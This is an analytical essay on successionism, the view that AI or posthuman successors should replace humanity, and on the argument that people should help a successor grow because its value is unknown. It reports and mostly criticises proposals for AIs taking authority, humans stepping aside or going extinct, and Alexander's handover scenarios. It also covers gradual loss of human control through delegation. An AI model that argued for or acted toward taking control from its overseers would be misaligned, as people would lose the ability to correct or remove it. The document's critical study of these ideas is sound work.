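# Should humanity help a superior posthuman successor grow? The argument from its unknown absolute value

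## The claim and where it comes from

Successionism is the view that it would be desirable for beings greater than humans to take over the future, and that people should not resist this even if humans lose a great deal. Most successionists today work in or around technology and expect an artificial intelligence to take over, but the view applies equally to distant human descendants with altered genes or brain implants.

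Writers on this subject use its terms loosely. In this report, a posthuman is a being whose central capacities far exceed those of any present human, whether it descends from humans biologically or is built. A successor is a posthuman, or a society of posthumans, that replaces humanity as the main shaper of the future. Succession is this change, which humans may or may not survive.

One argument is that if a posthuman successor is to follow humanity, people should help it grow, because it may have very great value in itself and nobody can measure how great. This sounds odd at first, since not knowing what a thing is worth is more often a reason to leave it alone.

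### Three theses

People who favour succession tend to claim all at once that it will happen, that it would be good, and that people should help it along. These are separate claims. Someone can predict succession without recommending it, just as an astronomer can predict that the Sun will scorch the Earth without wanting it to. Someone can also think succession would be good but deny that anyone must work for it, perhaps because the work would demand too much of living people. Even a person who thinks succession would be a misfortune might help, because they believe a successor is coming and prefer a decent one to a bad one.

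*Why I Am Not a Successionist* takes a view close to this last position. It agrees that trying to build a worthy AI successor would be worthwhile if human extinction were nearly certain, but rejects choosing such a successor over humanity's own descendants on the grounds that the AI would be "better".

### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial, error and reward, and he won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He laid out a four-step case for succession to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025). First, no government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant point of view about how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works. Third, they will not stop at the human level, so superintelligence will follow. Fourth,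 the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. Sutton concludes that succession, either to AI or to AI-augmented humans, is inevitable.

Even if every step is correct, the conclusion is only a forecast about who will hold power. Whether the new holders would be good is a separate question, as Sutton concedes when he says succession could have good or bad outcomes. Patel accepted every step and the conclusion, but continued to raise objections.

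Sutton's forecast is also less certain than he makes it sound. It depends mostly on the last step, which he supports only by saying that it seems clear. Among humans, the cleverest people do not reliably run things. A defender can reply that differences between people are tiny compared with the gap between people and chimpanzees, and chimpanzees have little control over what happens to their forests. That may be so, but chimpanzees did not design humans, and people who design their successors may have choices that chimpanzees did not.

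Sutton relies on the point about divided authority to show that nobody can halt succession. The same point raises a problem for anyone who wants to argue that humanity has a duty to help. If no one can act for humanity to stop a successor, no one can act for humanity to help it either, and "humanity should help" becomes advice for particular laboratories, states and people. Inevitability raises a similar problem, because if succession will come whatever anyone does, help can change only when it comes and what it is like.

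Sutton gives separate reasons for thinking that succession would be good. He told Patel that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so working out intelligence would be a triumph of science and the humanities. He then asked his listeners to take the point of view of the universe, whose history he divides into four stages: dust gathers into stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life now gives rise to designed entities. He describes plants, animals and humans as replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Designers, he argues, understand what they make, so they can change it faster and in more ways. He thinks people should be proud to have started this transition. He said people can choose whether to regard the machines as offspring or strangers, though he found it strange that such a strong feeling could be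 a choice.

This may be fair as history, but a later stage is not better merely because it is later. To conclude that the sequence is good, Sutton needs a standard by which design is better than replication, and he offers understanding. Present designers probably don't meet that standard. Patel worried that people would very quickly be giving great power to "entities we don't fully understand".

Patel also denied that kinship would settle anything, since the Nazis were human and most people would be troubled by handing power to a future generation of them. Sutton answered that much depends on how one feels about change, and that he is open to it because he thinks the current situation is "pretty bad". Patel replied that even a Russian who was sick of the tsar would have wanted to know what kind of change the Bolsheviks offered before supporting their revolution. Patel's argument is stronger,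 because unhappiness with how things are is a reason to want some change but does not support any particular one.

Sutton says less about whether people should help. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that "we should not resist" succession, even though the machines may displace humans from existence. He goes a little further in *The future of AI*, a lecture abstract, where he suggests viewing AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, "in which case" people should embrace it with courage and pride. But people can put up with something inevitable without being proud of it.

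Talking with Patel, Sutton argued against steering the far future at all. He thought it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future evolve as one wants, hoped that change would be voluntary, and advised people to attend to their families and their own local goals. By that standard, a campaign to help a successor grow is about as presumptuous as a campaign to stop one. In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore relays another remark by Sutton, from a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, that losing humans would be OK if they really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. The remark was conditional, and nobody has shown that humans are holding the universe back.

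### Moravec and Dietrich

Earlier writers stated the duty more bluntly. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the idea its best-known image in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that human genes, after four billion years of arms race with one another, "have finally outsmarted themselves". In the "post-biological" life to come, machines would flourish in humanity's place as "the children of our minds", a phrase Truthdig quotes. In *Robot* (1999), he concluded that people should give these offspring every advantage and bow out once they themselves have nothing left to contribute.

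That is a call to help in the full sense, but it rests on a comparison to parenthood, which Sutton also uses. Parents do not usually help their children because the children will be magnificent. Their reason for helping would apply to an ordinary child too, and it would not extend to a stranger, however magnificent.

Eric Dietrich, a philosopher at Binghamton University, argues from moral quality rather than kinship in *After the Humans are Gone* (2007). His thesis is that the best thing that could happen to humans and the rest of life on Earth would be for people to develop intelligent machines and then bring about their own extinction. He begins with the damage humans do to other species, citing the biologist E. O. Wilson's 2002 estimate that half of all species will be extinct in a hundred years at current rates of destruction. He then turns to the damage humans do to each other, much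 of which he traces to evolution. He reports that having a stepfather is the best predictor that a child will suffer abuse, and compares this with langur monkeys, among whom a new dominant male kills the infants of the previous one. If such behaviour is innate, he argues, educating people out of it will either fail or require draconian measures.

Dietrich thinks art and science used to justify keeping humans around in spite of all this, but machines could now carry on both. He concludes that people should build machines that implement the best available moral theories, the ones that apply fairly to all beings, and then "exit, stage left".

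Two steps in Dietrich's argument are weak. First, upbringing and law may still change behaviour that has evolutionary roots, and most stepfathers may harm nobody even if statistics show that stepfathers are a risk. Second, to get from good machines to a world without humans, he needs a reason why the two could not share a planet. If the machines were as capable and decent as he hopes, they might restrain or teach humans instead of outliving them, and he does not explain why that would fail.

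The objection Dietrich takes most seriously is that the machines might feel no awe, because they would be given a complete scientific outlook and would never have taken thunder for a god. Without awe, they might make no art and no deep science, and would spend their lives being good stewards. Dietrich connects this with the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that the more comprehensible the universe seems, the more pointless it also seems. He replies that the problems of philosophy would astonish the machines just as they astonish people: why consciousness resists explanation, where the sense of free will comes from, and what morality is. He does not argue that wonder is dispensable so long as everyone behaves well, so even for him a successor needs more than good conduct.

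He thinks he knows roughly what the machines would be worth, because people would decide what to put into them. No part of his argument depends on their value being unknown.

### The worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market-research company, has built a podcast series and a symposium around the phrase "worthy successor". He explained it in *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI*, a May 2024 interview on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less anything a human mind can.) A worthy successor is an intelligence "to whom you would feel comfortable giving the keys", so that it, rather than humanity, determines the future. Faggella calls the definition intentionally subjective and accepts that some people will say nothing could ever meet it.

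His own standard has two parts, the "continued blooming of the good" and the ability to keep the torch of life alight. He would lean toward an entity that is conscious, one with a movie playing in its head as he puts it, and away from one that pursues a single narrow goal. A machine that consumed stars and did brilliant things, but felt nothing and kept optimising for one fixed end, would be unworthy. He also described what would persuade him in practice:

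- The machine could explain, in terms humans can follow, vast ideas that humans could never have found for themselves, and it could give an account of its own goals.
- It could describe its inner life, and perhaps pass samples of its experiences into a human brain, experiences as far from ours as ours are from a gerbil's.
- It could produce objects apparently out of thin air, with technology as far beyond people as human technology is beyond lemurs.

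If the machine met those criteria, he would probably hand over control. He said that how it treated humans might be another criterion, but he was not sure how far anyone could trust its assurances about that. The same doubt should apply to the other criteria. The machine's account of its own goals is also an assurance, and its marvels with matter are evidence of its power, which was never in question.

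Faggella gave two arguments for eventually making such a being, using terms from the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza. *Conatus* is a living thing's drive to persist, and *potentia* is everything in its power to do so, such as a shell, an eye or a language. His first argument is that life should keep exploring new powers because they make new goods possible. At one time, nothing on Earth could see. Everything people now value, such as romantic love, cooking or service to a community, became possible only because life acquired new powers, and a sea snail could not have had such goals. Most powers have yet to appear, and he thinks it would be hard to claim seriously that the highest goods have already been reached. His second argument is that asteroids, the ageing Sun or a hostile species may one day threaten life from Earth, and beings stronger than humans would be better able to keep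 it going.

The argument about undiscovered goods is the more interesting of the two, but it has an obvious gap. New powers brought new evils along with the new goods. A sea snail, for example, is capable of neither love nor torture. The record gives us as much reason to expect that greater beings will be capable of unknown evils as of unknown goods.

Faggella does not want a race to build AGI. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, he said he would not accept just any successor, and that people should not pursue the good by "violating what we have today". He still expects humanity to dwindle, and hopes the decline will not be horrible.

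Martin Rees, an astrophysicist and former president of the Royal Society, has a shorter test, which is whether the successors are conscious. Rees (2015), in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, observed that experts disagree mostly about how fast advanced AI will come and much less about the direction of change. He also warned against dismissing capable robots as "zombies" that act intelligently but experience nothing. Ten years later he was a guest on Faggella's podcast, and the subtitle of The Trajectory's *Martin Rees* (2025) summarizes his position: "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". According to the episode description, which is in the podcast's words and may be stronger than his own, he regards humanity as a stepping stone and considers a squandered chance to seed a more diverse future a greater tragedy than the loss of the species.

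If the machines feel nothing, Rees's reason for stepping aside no longer holds. But their being conscious would settle less than the subtitle implies, because a conscious being can be miserable or cruel.

### The New York symposium

In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only meeting of people with such views at the New York Academy of Sciences. The fullest account is Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), whose reporter had to agree to name only the keynote speakers. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that help shape US AI policy.

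In his talk, Faggella suggested that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity, which carries it for now, may not be its best carrier. If AI could take consciousness much further, and produce forms of bliss and moral value that no human can imagine, he asked, why not let it? The audience applauded loudly.

Over drinks afterwards, the guests disagreed about a good deal. Some were transhumanists, who want to remake humans with technology and preserve some version of them. Others hoped for descendants that would leave humanity behind altogether. A biologist wanted AI to work out how best to merge with people and then to control its own evolution, and he conceded that only a select group of humans would survive. A researcher from a large AI company did not mind if no humans survived, because AI systems learn from human text and so the human spirit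 would in some sense live on. This is survival only in a weak sense, since a library also preserves human text and few people would call it a continuation of the species.

Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, dissented. He wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing and insisted that "there is an option out there where AI is just a tool for us". Faggella called him brave and told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Carson's remark challenges the forecast as well as the values, because if AI can remain a tool, no successor need appear and the question of what people owe one doesn't arise.

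It is hard to say how many people think like Carson's audience. Vox denies that the view is fringe and traces its growth through two episodes. In 2015, Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over. In 2022, the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement for developing advanced AI as fast as possible. In remarks that Landymore relays, Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality and a critic of Silicon Valley, says he believes the number is small but that these people are very influential. A guest list isn't enough to show which account is right, since some people go to a symposium out of curiosity and at least one went to object.

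### The argument from unknown value

Dietrich, Rees and Faggella each name something that would make a successor good: sound morals, consciousness, a set of impressive signs. The argument from unknown value does without any such test. A being far greater than humans might be valuable in ways that humans are unable to recognise, and its defenders count this as a reason to assist it. Faggella's point about undiscovered goods is a close relation, as is an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky made in 1999, that a greater mind may discover what matters where humans have failed to. The argument has four premises:

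1. A successor may have very great absolute value, meaning value in itself and from no particular party's standpoint.
2. People cannot tell how much absolute value it will have.
3. Helping the successor grow is the best way to secure that value.
4. Nothing that people owe to others or to themselves outweighs this.

If all four are true, people should help the successor grow. Ignorance of its value does not by itself support this conclusion, because a person who cannot tell what something is worth may reasonably wait and find out more. Ignorance becomes a reason to act now only when combined with the claim that helping is the best way to secure the value.

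## What helping a successor grow can mean

Anyone who claims that helping a successor grow is the best way to secure its value needs to explain what they mean by "grow", "help" and "best". Each word can mean several things, and some of those meanings make the claim more plausible than others.

### Three kinds of growth

A successor could grow in capability (how much it can do), well-being (how well its life goes for it, if its life can go well or badly), or moral understanding (how well it grasps what matters and why). People who talk about making AI grow usually mean capability, because engineers know how to increase it and roughly how to measure it.

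Suppose a company's engineers give a machine that designs medicines ten times as much computing power. It will probably design more medicines. If it feels nothing, it will be no better off, and if failed designs frustrate it, it may now have ten times as many frustrations. It will also be no wiser about whether it is wrong to test a drug on people without their consent, though it may get better at hiding such tests. The engineers could make it happier by removing its frustration, but if frustration drove it to check its work, its designs would get worse. If they taught it ethics, it might refuse profitable work and feel terrible about what it had already done.

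Growth in capability can damage the being that grows. Sutton, talking with Patel, imagined a digital mind that sends a copy of itself to study Indonesia and then absorbs everything the copy has learned. The new material could contain viruses or hidden goals, and Sutton warned that it "could be your destruction rather than your increment in knowledge". A successor that rushes to grow might end up with values that neither it nor its makers chose.

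Sutton also told Patel that he likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. By this definition, a being can become much more intelligent without its goals improving. Perhaps a greater mind would also discover which goals are worth having, as Yudkowsky argued in 1999, but that claim needs its own defence.

This is a difficulty for the argument from unknown value. If a successor has very great value, that value presumably depends on how it lives and uses its powers, not just on having them. People can supply chips and electricity, but they know much less about how to make an alien mind happy or wise. The help they are best at giving may therefore add little of the value they hope for.

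### What each form of help costs

Help can mean anything from leaving a successor in peace to dying out for its sake. The table below starts with the kind of help that requires the least sacrifice from humans.

| Form of help | What humans give up | Can they take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Not harming it | Some uses of it, such as painful experiments | Yes, at any time |
| Caring for its welfare | Money, computing time, research | Mostly, though a being made with needs will go on having them |
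| Educating it | Time, and any secrets the lessons reveal | Only if people can still restore an earlier copy |
| Giving it resources | Energy, land, chips, money | While humans have the law and the force to do so |
| Giving it authority | The final say over some public matters | While someone is able to dismiss it |
| Stepping aside | Any real say over the future | Only if the successor agrees |
| Accepting extinction | Everything | No |

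The kinds of help that take a lot of resources are mostly the permanent ones. Education is an exception, because it takes few resources but is very hard to undo.

A reason to give help that requires little sacrifice is not automatically a reason to give help that requires a lot. Someone who refuses to torture a machine because it might be conscious has no reason yet to let it run a country. But the first kind of help can turn into the second if treating AI systems decently comes to include giving them political rights. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton, in a 2023 talk in Toronto, said that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, and that people might do better to regard some of them as citizens. He made exceptions for systems such as self-driving cars. One AI citizen would take very little from humans, but software is easy to copy, and a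 million copies with a vote each could outvote a large city.

Stepping aside or dying out would help a successor only if humans were in its way. The Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a successor able to collect the rest would gain almost nothing from the share that humans live on. Humans might still obstruct it, for instance by attacking it, but that would only be a reason to let it defend itself, not a reason to die out.

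### Alexander on handover

In the autumn of 2026, people in and around the AI industry argued mostly about whether to give AIs authority. The essayist Scott Alexander took one side in *Against Against Handover*, published in October on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He thought critics of successionism were treating two views as one. "True successionism", which he calls very bad, holds that AIs should take over even if they kill humans or steamroll their interests. "Handoverism", which he finds plausible, holds that humans should put their own interests first, but that AIs in positions of control may serve those interests well if they are aligned (they reliably pursue what people want them to pursue).

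A successionist and a handoverist could vote for the same AI for different reasons. The handoverist expects it to govern humans well and should want it removed if it governs badly. The successionist wants the future to belong to the AI, or to whatever comes after it. Alexander's definition of successionism is harsher than the usual one and would leave out someone like Faggella, who wants a successor but does not want it to violate what people have today.

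Alexander bases his case for handover on the liberal view that government is a service provider. If robots collected rubbish more safely and cleanly than people, cities would use robots, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently. He thinks people recoil from rule by AI because they see government as the highest expression of a nation's life, and so value having one of their own in charge for its own sake. He then describes five arrangements, from the weakest to the strongest.

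The weakest is "Kemalist AI", Alexander's proposal to build military AIs that are loyal to democracy itself rather than to any person or group. Today, a president who wants to be a tyrant needs workers to keep the economy going and soldiers to keep order, and most of them believe in democracy. AI could replace both groups. If military AIs then obeyed the president, he could stage a coup whenever he liked. If they needed joint orders from the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, those few people could divide the world among themselves. A majority of voters could in theory approve each order with private digital keys, but Alexander doubts that anyone would set this up. He admits that his proposal is already a kind of handover, because the government would ultimately depend on what its AIs believed. He thinks today's governments depend on what their soldiers believe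 in much the same way, though the new arrangement would be more final.

A guardian of democracy must decide when democracy is in danger, and may decide wrongly. Turkey's army long saw itself as the guardian of the republic Mustafa Kemal Atatürk founded, and in that role it removed elected governments more than once. Human soldiers at least disagree with one another and eventually retire, whereas an army of identical AIs might all make the same mistake at once.

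In the next arrangement, described in "President Claude", AIs hold office as well as guard it. Alexander imagines a constitutional amendment that lets an AI stand for president. In 2028 voters can choose between JD Vance, Marco Rubio, Gavin Newsom, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Claude 10, an imaginary future version of Anthropic's AI. Claude 10 is cleverer than the others and cannot lie. It wants only to serve the American people and the world, it asks for advice where it is weak, and its policies are closer to yours than any other candidate's. Alexander asks whether you would vote for it. He argues that white Americans who voted for Barack Obama cannot have cared much about having a president who looked like them, and presumably wanted competence and decency. He also thinks that if politics kept getting worse at the recent rate for fifty more years, the result would probably be dictatorship,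 civil war or annihilation.

If everything in the story is true, it is hard to argue against voting for Claude 10. But real voters would have to find out whether it was true, and even a dishonest AI would claim to be incapable of lying. They would also need a way to correct a mistake. An ordinary president who loses an election has to leave because officials and soldiers will not obey him if he stays. If the soldiers are also AIs, as in Alexander's weaker arrangement, humans could remove an AI president only with the help of other AIs.

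President Claude is also a poor example of the successor that the argument from unknown value is about. Alexander makes it trustworthy by giving it no wants of its own, whereas people who hope for a magnificent successor expect it to have a rich life and its own purposes. A mind with such purposes would be harder to trust with an office that exists to serve others. Even a complete case for handover would therefore give little support to the claim that people should help a successor for its own sake.

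Alexander calls the arrangement at the far end of his scale "God". The scientist and writer Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes him as saying that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's, perhaps by simply asking it to "arrange the world as you see fit". This form of handover gives away as much control as succession does and differs only in motive. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, and she asks where most of humanity would get to consent. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the big companies holds some version of handoverism, with a higher share among people in core roles inside them. The estimate is an impression rather than a survey result, and Teslo had lived in San Francisco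 for three weeks when she wrote her essay.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected handover in November 2026, after Axios reported that the idea was common inside his company. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces his reply. He wrote that, since Greek and Roman times, advocates of autocracy have promised better and faster decisions. He argued that even if they were right, people should not trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and that the same argument "applies word for word" to government by AI. His argument is a reply to Alexander's picture of the state as a service provider, because people may want to run their own affairs even if someone else would run them better. It is weaker against President Claude, who would have won a free election, than against the godlike AI, which nobody could vote out.

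### Ball's silent consensus

Alexander's voters get to decide, but Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, worries that nobody will. In a Harvard lecture that he adapted for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he described a "silent consensus" that human primacy is going to end. In his account, some people in the industry like the idea and others are resigned to it, but they all find it very hard to picture any other future that could survive superintelligent machines. He does not claim that they are plotting to end human primacy.

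Ball describes a hypothetical company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and run factories. Once the company does better than rivals that still rely on people, human managers only slow it down, and its owners have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI systems. If the same thing happens across the economy, the market may come to serve what machines demand as much as what people want. This can happen without the machines rebelling or the owners wanting anyone to lose power. Each decision to delegate can be sensible, but in the end humans are no longer in control, though they may live very comfortably.

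In the table's terms, Ball describes people moving from giving resources to stepping aside without ever choosing to. This is his most useful point, because it means a person can't safely agree to one kind of help and assume the rest will remain optional. It is uncertain how far this would go. The law can require a human director to sign a contract even when this slows things down, and societies already accept many rules that cost them money. But a country that kept such rules might lose business to one that dropped them, and a company that ignored AI would fall behind much sooner. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon has said that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI, whatever they intended.

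Ball's reasons for wanting humans to stay in charge are weaker than his account of how they might lose control. Ball, who calls himself a human chauvinist, argues that human primacy rests on the past and not on intellect. He says humans came up out of the mud, discovered morality and law, and made the civilisation that machines would take over. He adds that a citizen does not lose his standing when his neighbour has better judgment. That is true, but the neighbour has standing too, so the comparison supports a right to run one's own life and share in government, not a right for one group always to have the final say over another. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* reprints the lecture with a note that the views are Ball's own.

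### The courses that helping must beat

To show that helping a successor grow is best, we must show that it is better not only than fighting one, but also than never creating one, delaying, building only tools, living alongside a greater being without giving way to it, and becoming posthuman ourselves.

Never creating a successor would lose whatever value it might have had, but would take nothing from any existing being. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely and dislikes handover himself, concludes in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) that every other alternative to handover he knows of is either worse or too unstable to last. But one generation cannot bind the next, so in practice "never" would mean repeatedly deciding to wait.

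People who delay on purpose can use the time to learn what a successor would be like, but they need some way to make everyone wait. Mowshowitz discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants trustworthy AIs to stay ahead of untrustworthy ones and help people monitor them. Even this would require a cap on the speed of progress, and Mowshowitz says Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

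Building only tools would keep many of the benefits of AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed in November 2026, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Those limits would restrict power, but a weak machine could still have feelings. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, addressed that possibility in a paper that, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, called for the "neutralization" of AIs so that nobody would have grounds to say they deserved rights. He thinks this would make the systems less capable and less well aligned, and would set them against people. He argues that people who don't want AIs worthy of rights should consider not building them, or look at other designs. He is right that stripping an existing mind of its feelings is very different from making a machine that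 never had any, but people can't choose the harmless option without knowing which machines have feelings.

In Toronto, Sutton recommended living alongside greater beings. He argued that people with different goals manage to live together, so humans and independent AIs could too. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google supported him by claiming that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This is hard to believe, because humans have wiped out many species, mostly without meaning to, by hunting them or taking their land. Sutton's comparison also relies on people being roughly equal in power, since others are strong enough to stop an ordinary person who breaks the peace. Peace with much more capable beings would depend on their wanting it.

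If people became posthuman themselves, they would start from minds they already know can suffer and enjoy things, which they may not know about a machine. Sutton's forecast already allows for augmented humans, so people could choose this course over helping a separate AI without rejecting succession. It might still leave most people behind if only a few could afford the change, and a long series of small improvements could remove something valuable before anyone noticed.

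The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests a course that combines several of these. *Joe Carlsmith*, Faggella's notes to an interview on his podcast, describes Carlsmith's worthy successor as a civilisation that has grown wiser, not a single being. In this future, AI would be a set of tools rather than a replacement for humanity, and might help people become clearer thinkers, better philosophers and "truer to what is actually good".

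Carlsmith's idea is a serious challenge to the argument from unknown value. If people cannot tell what a successor would be worth, the obvious response is to improve their ability to tell. A wiser civilisation could still create a greater being later, with a better idea of what it was making. The plan depends on tools that improve people's thinking rather than simply persuade them, and users might find it hard to tell the difference. It also needs time, which the competing companies Ball describes may not allow. A defender of immediate help could reply that every year of delay is a year without the successor, but she would then have to show that this loss is larger than what people could learn by waiting.

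### The comparison with raising a child

People who want to help a successor often compare it to a child. Patel used the comparison more modestly, telling Sutton that parents should not set very tight goals for their children, such as a son becoming president or a daughter running Intel, but can reasonably try to give them good, robust values so that they behave decently if they gain power. He thought people might take the same attitude to AI.

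Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel did not think so, but said this doesn't stop parents from giving their children a good education. He suggested aiming for AI with integrity, meaning that it is honest and refuses requests that seem harmful. Sutton accepted that people try to teach their children general principles, but said children will still arrive at values that seem strange to their parents and grandparents.

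Patel has the stronger argument here. Parents who disagree about religion and politics can still agree to teach their children not to lie or hurt people, even though philosophers haven't settled ethics. Sutton's point about strange values is a reason to keep the lessons few and general, as Patel proposed. But Patel also wanted AI to have "steerable" values, and the comparison with parenting doesn't support that, because most people would think badly of parents who tried to raise a child they could still steer as an adult.

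Parents owe a child food, safety, affection, schooling and enough freedom to become an adult, because the child is theirs to look after and usually because they brought it into the world helpless. They do not owe it everything they own, or anything that belongs to other people. If the comparison with a successor holds, it supports the more limited kinds of help, such as care and education, and puts the duty on whoever makes the successor. A company that built a mind that needed help could not meet that duty by giving the mind authority over people who had no part in the decision.

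The comparison with raising a child fails where succession is most controversial. Children take over from their parents gradually, in millions of separate families, and one who grows up cruel still has to deal with neighbours, courts and voters. A successor would take over from every family at once, including those that never agreed to have it.

Parents also know roughly what a child will be like. They cannot predict its career or politics, but they know that it feels hunger and pain, that it will probably come to love people, and that its abilities will stay within the human range. They know this because they were babies once and have met many other people. Nobody has met a successor, and even if it cried, its makers could not be sure that it felt anything.

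## What absolute value means

The first premise of the argument from unknown value is that a successor may have very great absolute value. Philosophers have used "absolute value", and similar terms such as "intrinsic value" and "good, period", to draw at least four different contrasts, each of which gives the term a different sense. In some of these senses, a person could agree that a successor would have absolute value and still have no reason to help it grow.

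### Value in itself

A machine that designs medicines is good because sick people need medicines. If someone asks why getting medicines is good for them, the answer might be that they will recover. If someone then asks why recovery is good, the answer might be that they will stop suffering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses a similar chain of questions to explain the difference between usefulness and value in itself. Each thing in the chain gets its goodness from the next, and the chain has to end at something good in its own right. If all the patients died, the machine would lose its usefulness but keep any value it had in itself.

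The philosopher G. E. Moore tested whether a thing is good in itself by imagining it existing entirely alone and asking whether its existence would be good. We can apply this test to a successor by imagining a universe with nobody else in it. Most of what people look forward to from superintelligence, such as new drugs and cheap energy, then no longer counts, and we judge the successor by what goes on inside it. People who apply the test still disagree. Moore thought it absurd to prefer a world of nothing but pleasure to one with slightly less pleasure that also contained knowledge, love and the enjoyment of beauty. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good in itself, would prefer the first world.

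In *Two distinctions in goodness*, Korsgaard (2012) warns against confusing value in itself with value as an end. A widow may treasure her wedding ring for its own sake, but it is precious because of her marriage, not because of the metal. *A Distinction in Value* (1999) lists Korsgaard among several philosophers who think something can be valuable as an end even if its value doesn't depend only on its internal properties. Moravec's "children of our minds" might be valuable in the way the ring is. Someone could cherish them for their own sake because they are humanity's heirs, but would not have that reason to cherish identical minds built by strangers on another planet. People don't know what the successor would be like, but they already know whose heir it would be, so the argument from unknown value can't rely on this kind of value.

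### Good for someone

The encyclopedia also describes John, a healthy villain. His health is good for him, but many people would deny that it is good that he is healthy, and some would call it bad. Philosophers call the kind of goodness that John's health may lack "goodness simpliciter", or plain goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* notes that traditional utilitarians appeal to plain goodness when they say that people should create as much happiness as possible. Abma's *Good‐For and Good‐Simpliciter* surveys a continuing dispute over whether things worth having for their own sake are always good for someone, always plainly good, or sometimes one and sometimes the other.

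Suppose a successor spends a million years in delight, using energy it took from planets where other beings lived. Its life goes very well for it, but we can still ask whether it is good that such a life took place. Succession could also be bad for every human and yet good in absolute terms, and successionists who accept that humans will lose by it need to believe that it is. Someone who thinks that all value is value for someone can still add up gains and losses, but they would not count a more magnificent universe as a gain unless some being in it was better off.

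### Better than humanity, or better than nothing

We need a scale with a zero to call something good, rather than just better than something else. In *The Methods of Ethics*, a classic statement of utilitarianism, Henry Sidgwick (1907) described such a zero for pleasure and pain, a perfectly neutral feeling he called the "hedonistic zero". He measured pleasures upwards from it and counted pains as negative amounts of pleasure.

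Suppose that humanity's existence is worth −10 on a scale of this kind, because its miseries outweigh its joys, and a successor's existence is worth −5. The successor is superior to humanity, but its existence is still bad, so helping it grow would make things worse. If it doubled in size and everything in its life doubled too, its existence would be worth −10, the same as that of the humanity it replaced.

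The table compares this case with one in which both have positive value. It assumes that the values simply add up.

| Who exists | Humanity −10, successor −5 | Humanity +10, successor +5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Humanity only | −10 | +10 |
| Successor only | −5 | +5 |
| Both | −15 | +15 |

In the first case the successor is better than humans, but adding it to a world with humans makes that world worse. In the second case it is worse than humans, but adding it is still an improvement. Comparing the successor with humans tells us which of them should exist if only one can. To know whether a successor is worth having at all, or worth growing, we need to know how its value compares with zero.

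This is why the zero matters more here than any of the other contrasts. Words like "superior", "greater" and "higher" are comparative, but people who use them about a successor can easily assume that it must be good. Dietrich, for example, argues for replacing humans mostly by describing how badly they behave. Even if his description is entirely accurate, a machine could behave better than humans and still have a life not worth living.

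Few people would put humanity at −10. Sidgwick thought that most people take human life, as it is, to contain more happiness than misery. He pointed out that even an extreme pessimist, who believed life was always painful on the whole, could reasonably try to make it less painful. Such a pessimist might prefer the successor over humanity but would want the successor to stay small.

Sidgwick rejected the idea that survival is good in itself. If all life were as undesirable as some parts of his own had been, he wrote, he would judge anything that tended to preserve it "unmitigatedly bad". This is a problem for Faggella's requirement that a worthy successor keep the torch of life alight. A being that kept life going for billions of years would also prolong any suffering in it.

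Rønnow-Rasmussen (2023), in *Detaching Betterness From Value*, argues from examples that one thing can be better than another without being good in any sense, which would make "superior" an even weaker recommendation. Arithmetic like that in the table also requires all goods and evils to fit on one scale. But the writer Edmund Gurney held that extreme torture is so bad that no amount of moderate pain could equal it. Sidgwick replied that cautious people do not act as if they believed this, since they do not accept unlimited moderate pain to avoid the slightest extra risk of agony. If Gurney was right, one tortured mind could make a successor's society worse than another in which any number of members all had permanent mild toothache, though torture and toothache would both still be below zero.

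### Kant on dignity and price

Immanuel Kant thought that persons have a kind of worth that does not belong on a scale. McManus, in *Kant's Theory of Human Dignity*, quotes the best-known passage on this, from the *Groundwork* of 1785. Things that serve people's needs have a "market price", things that suit their taste have a "fancy price", and whatever makes it possible for something to be an end in itself has "an inner value, that is, dignity". People can exchange a thing with a price for something of equal worth, but nothing is equivalent to a being with dignity. That is why a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to get organs for five dying ones.

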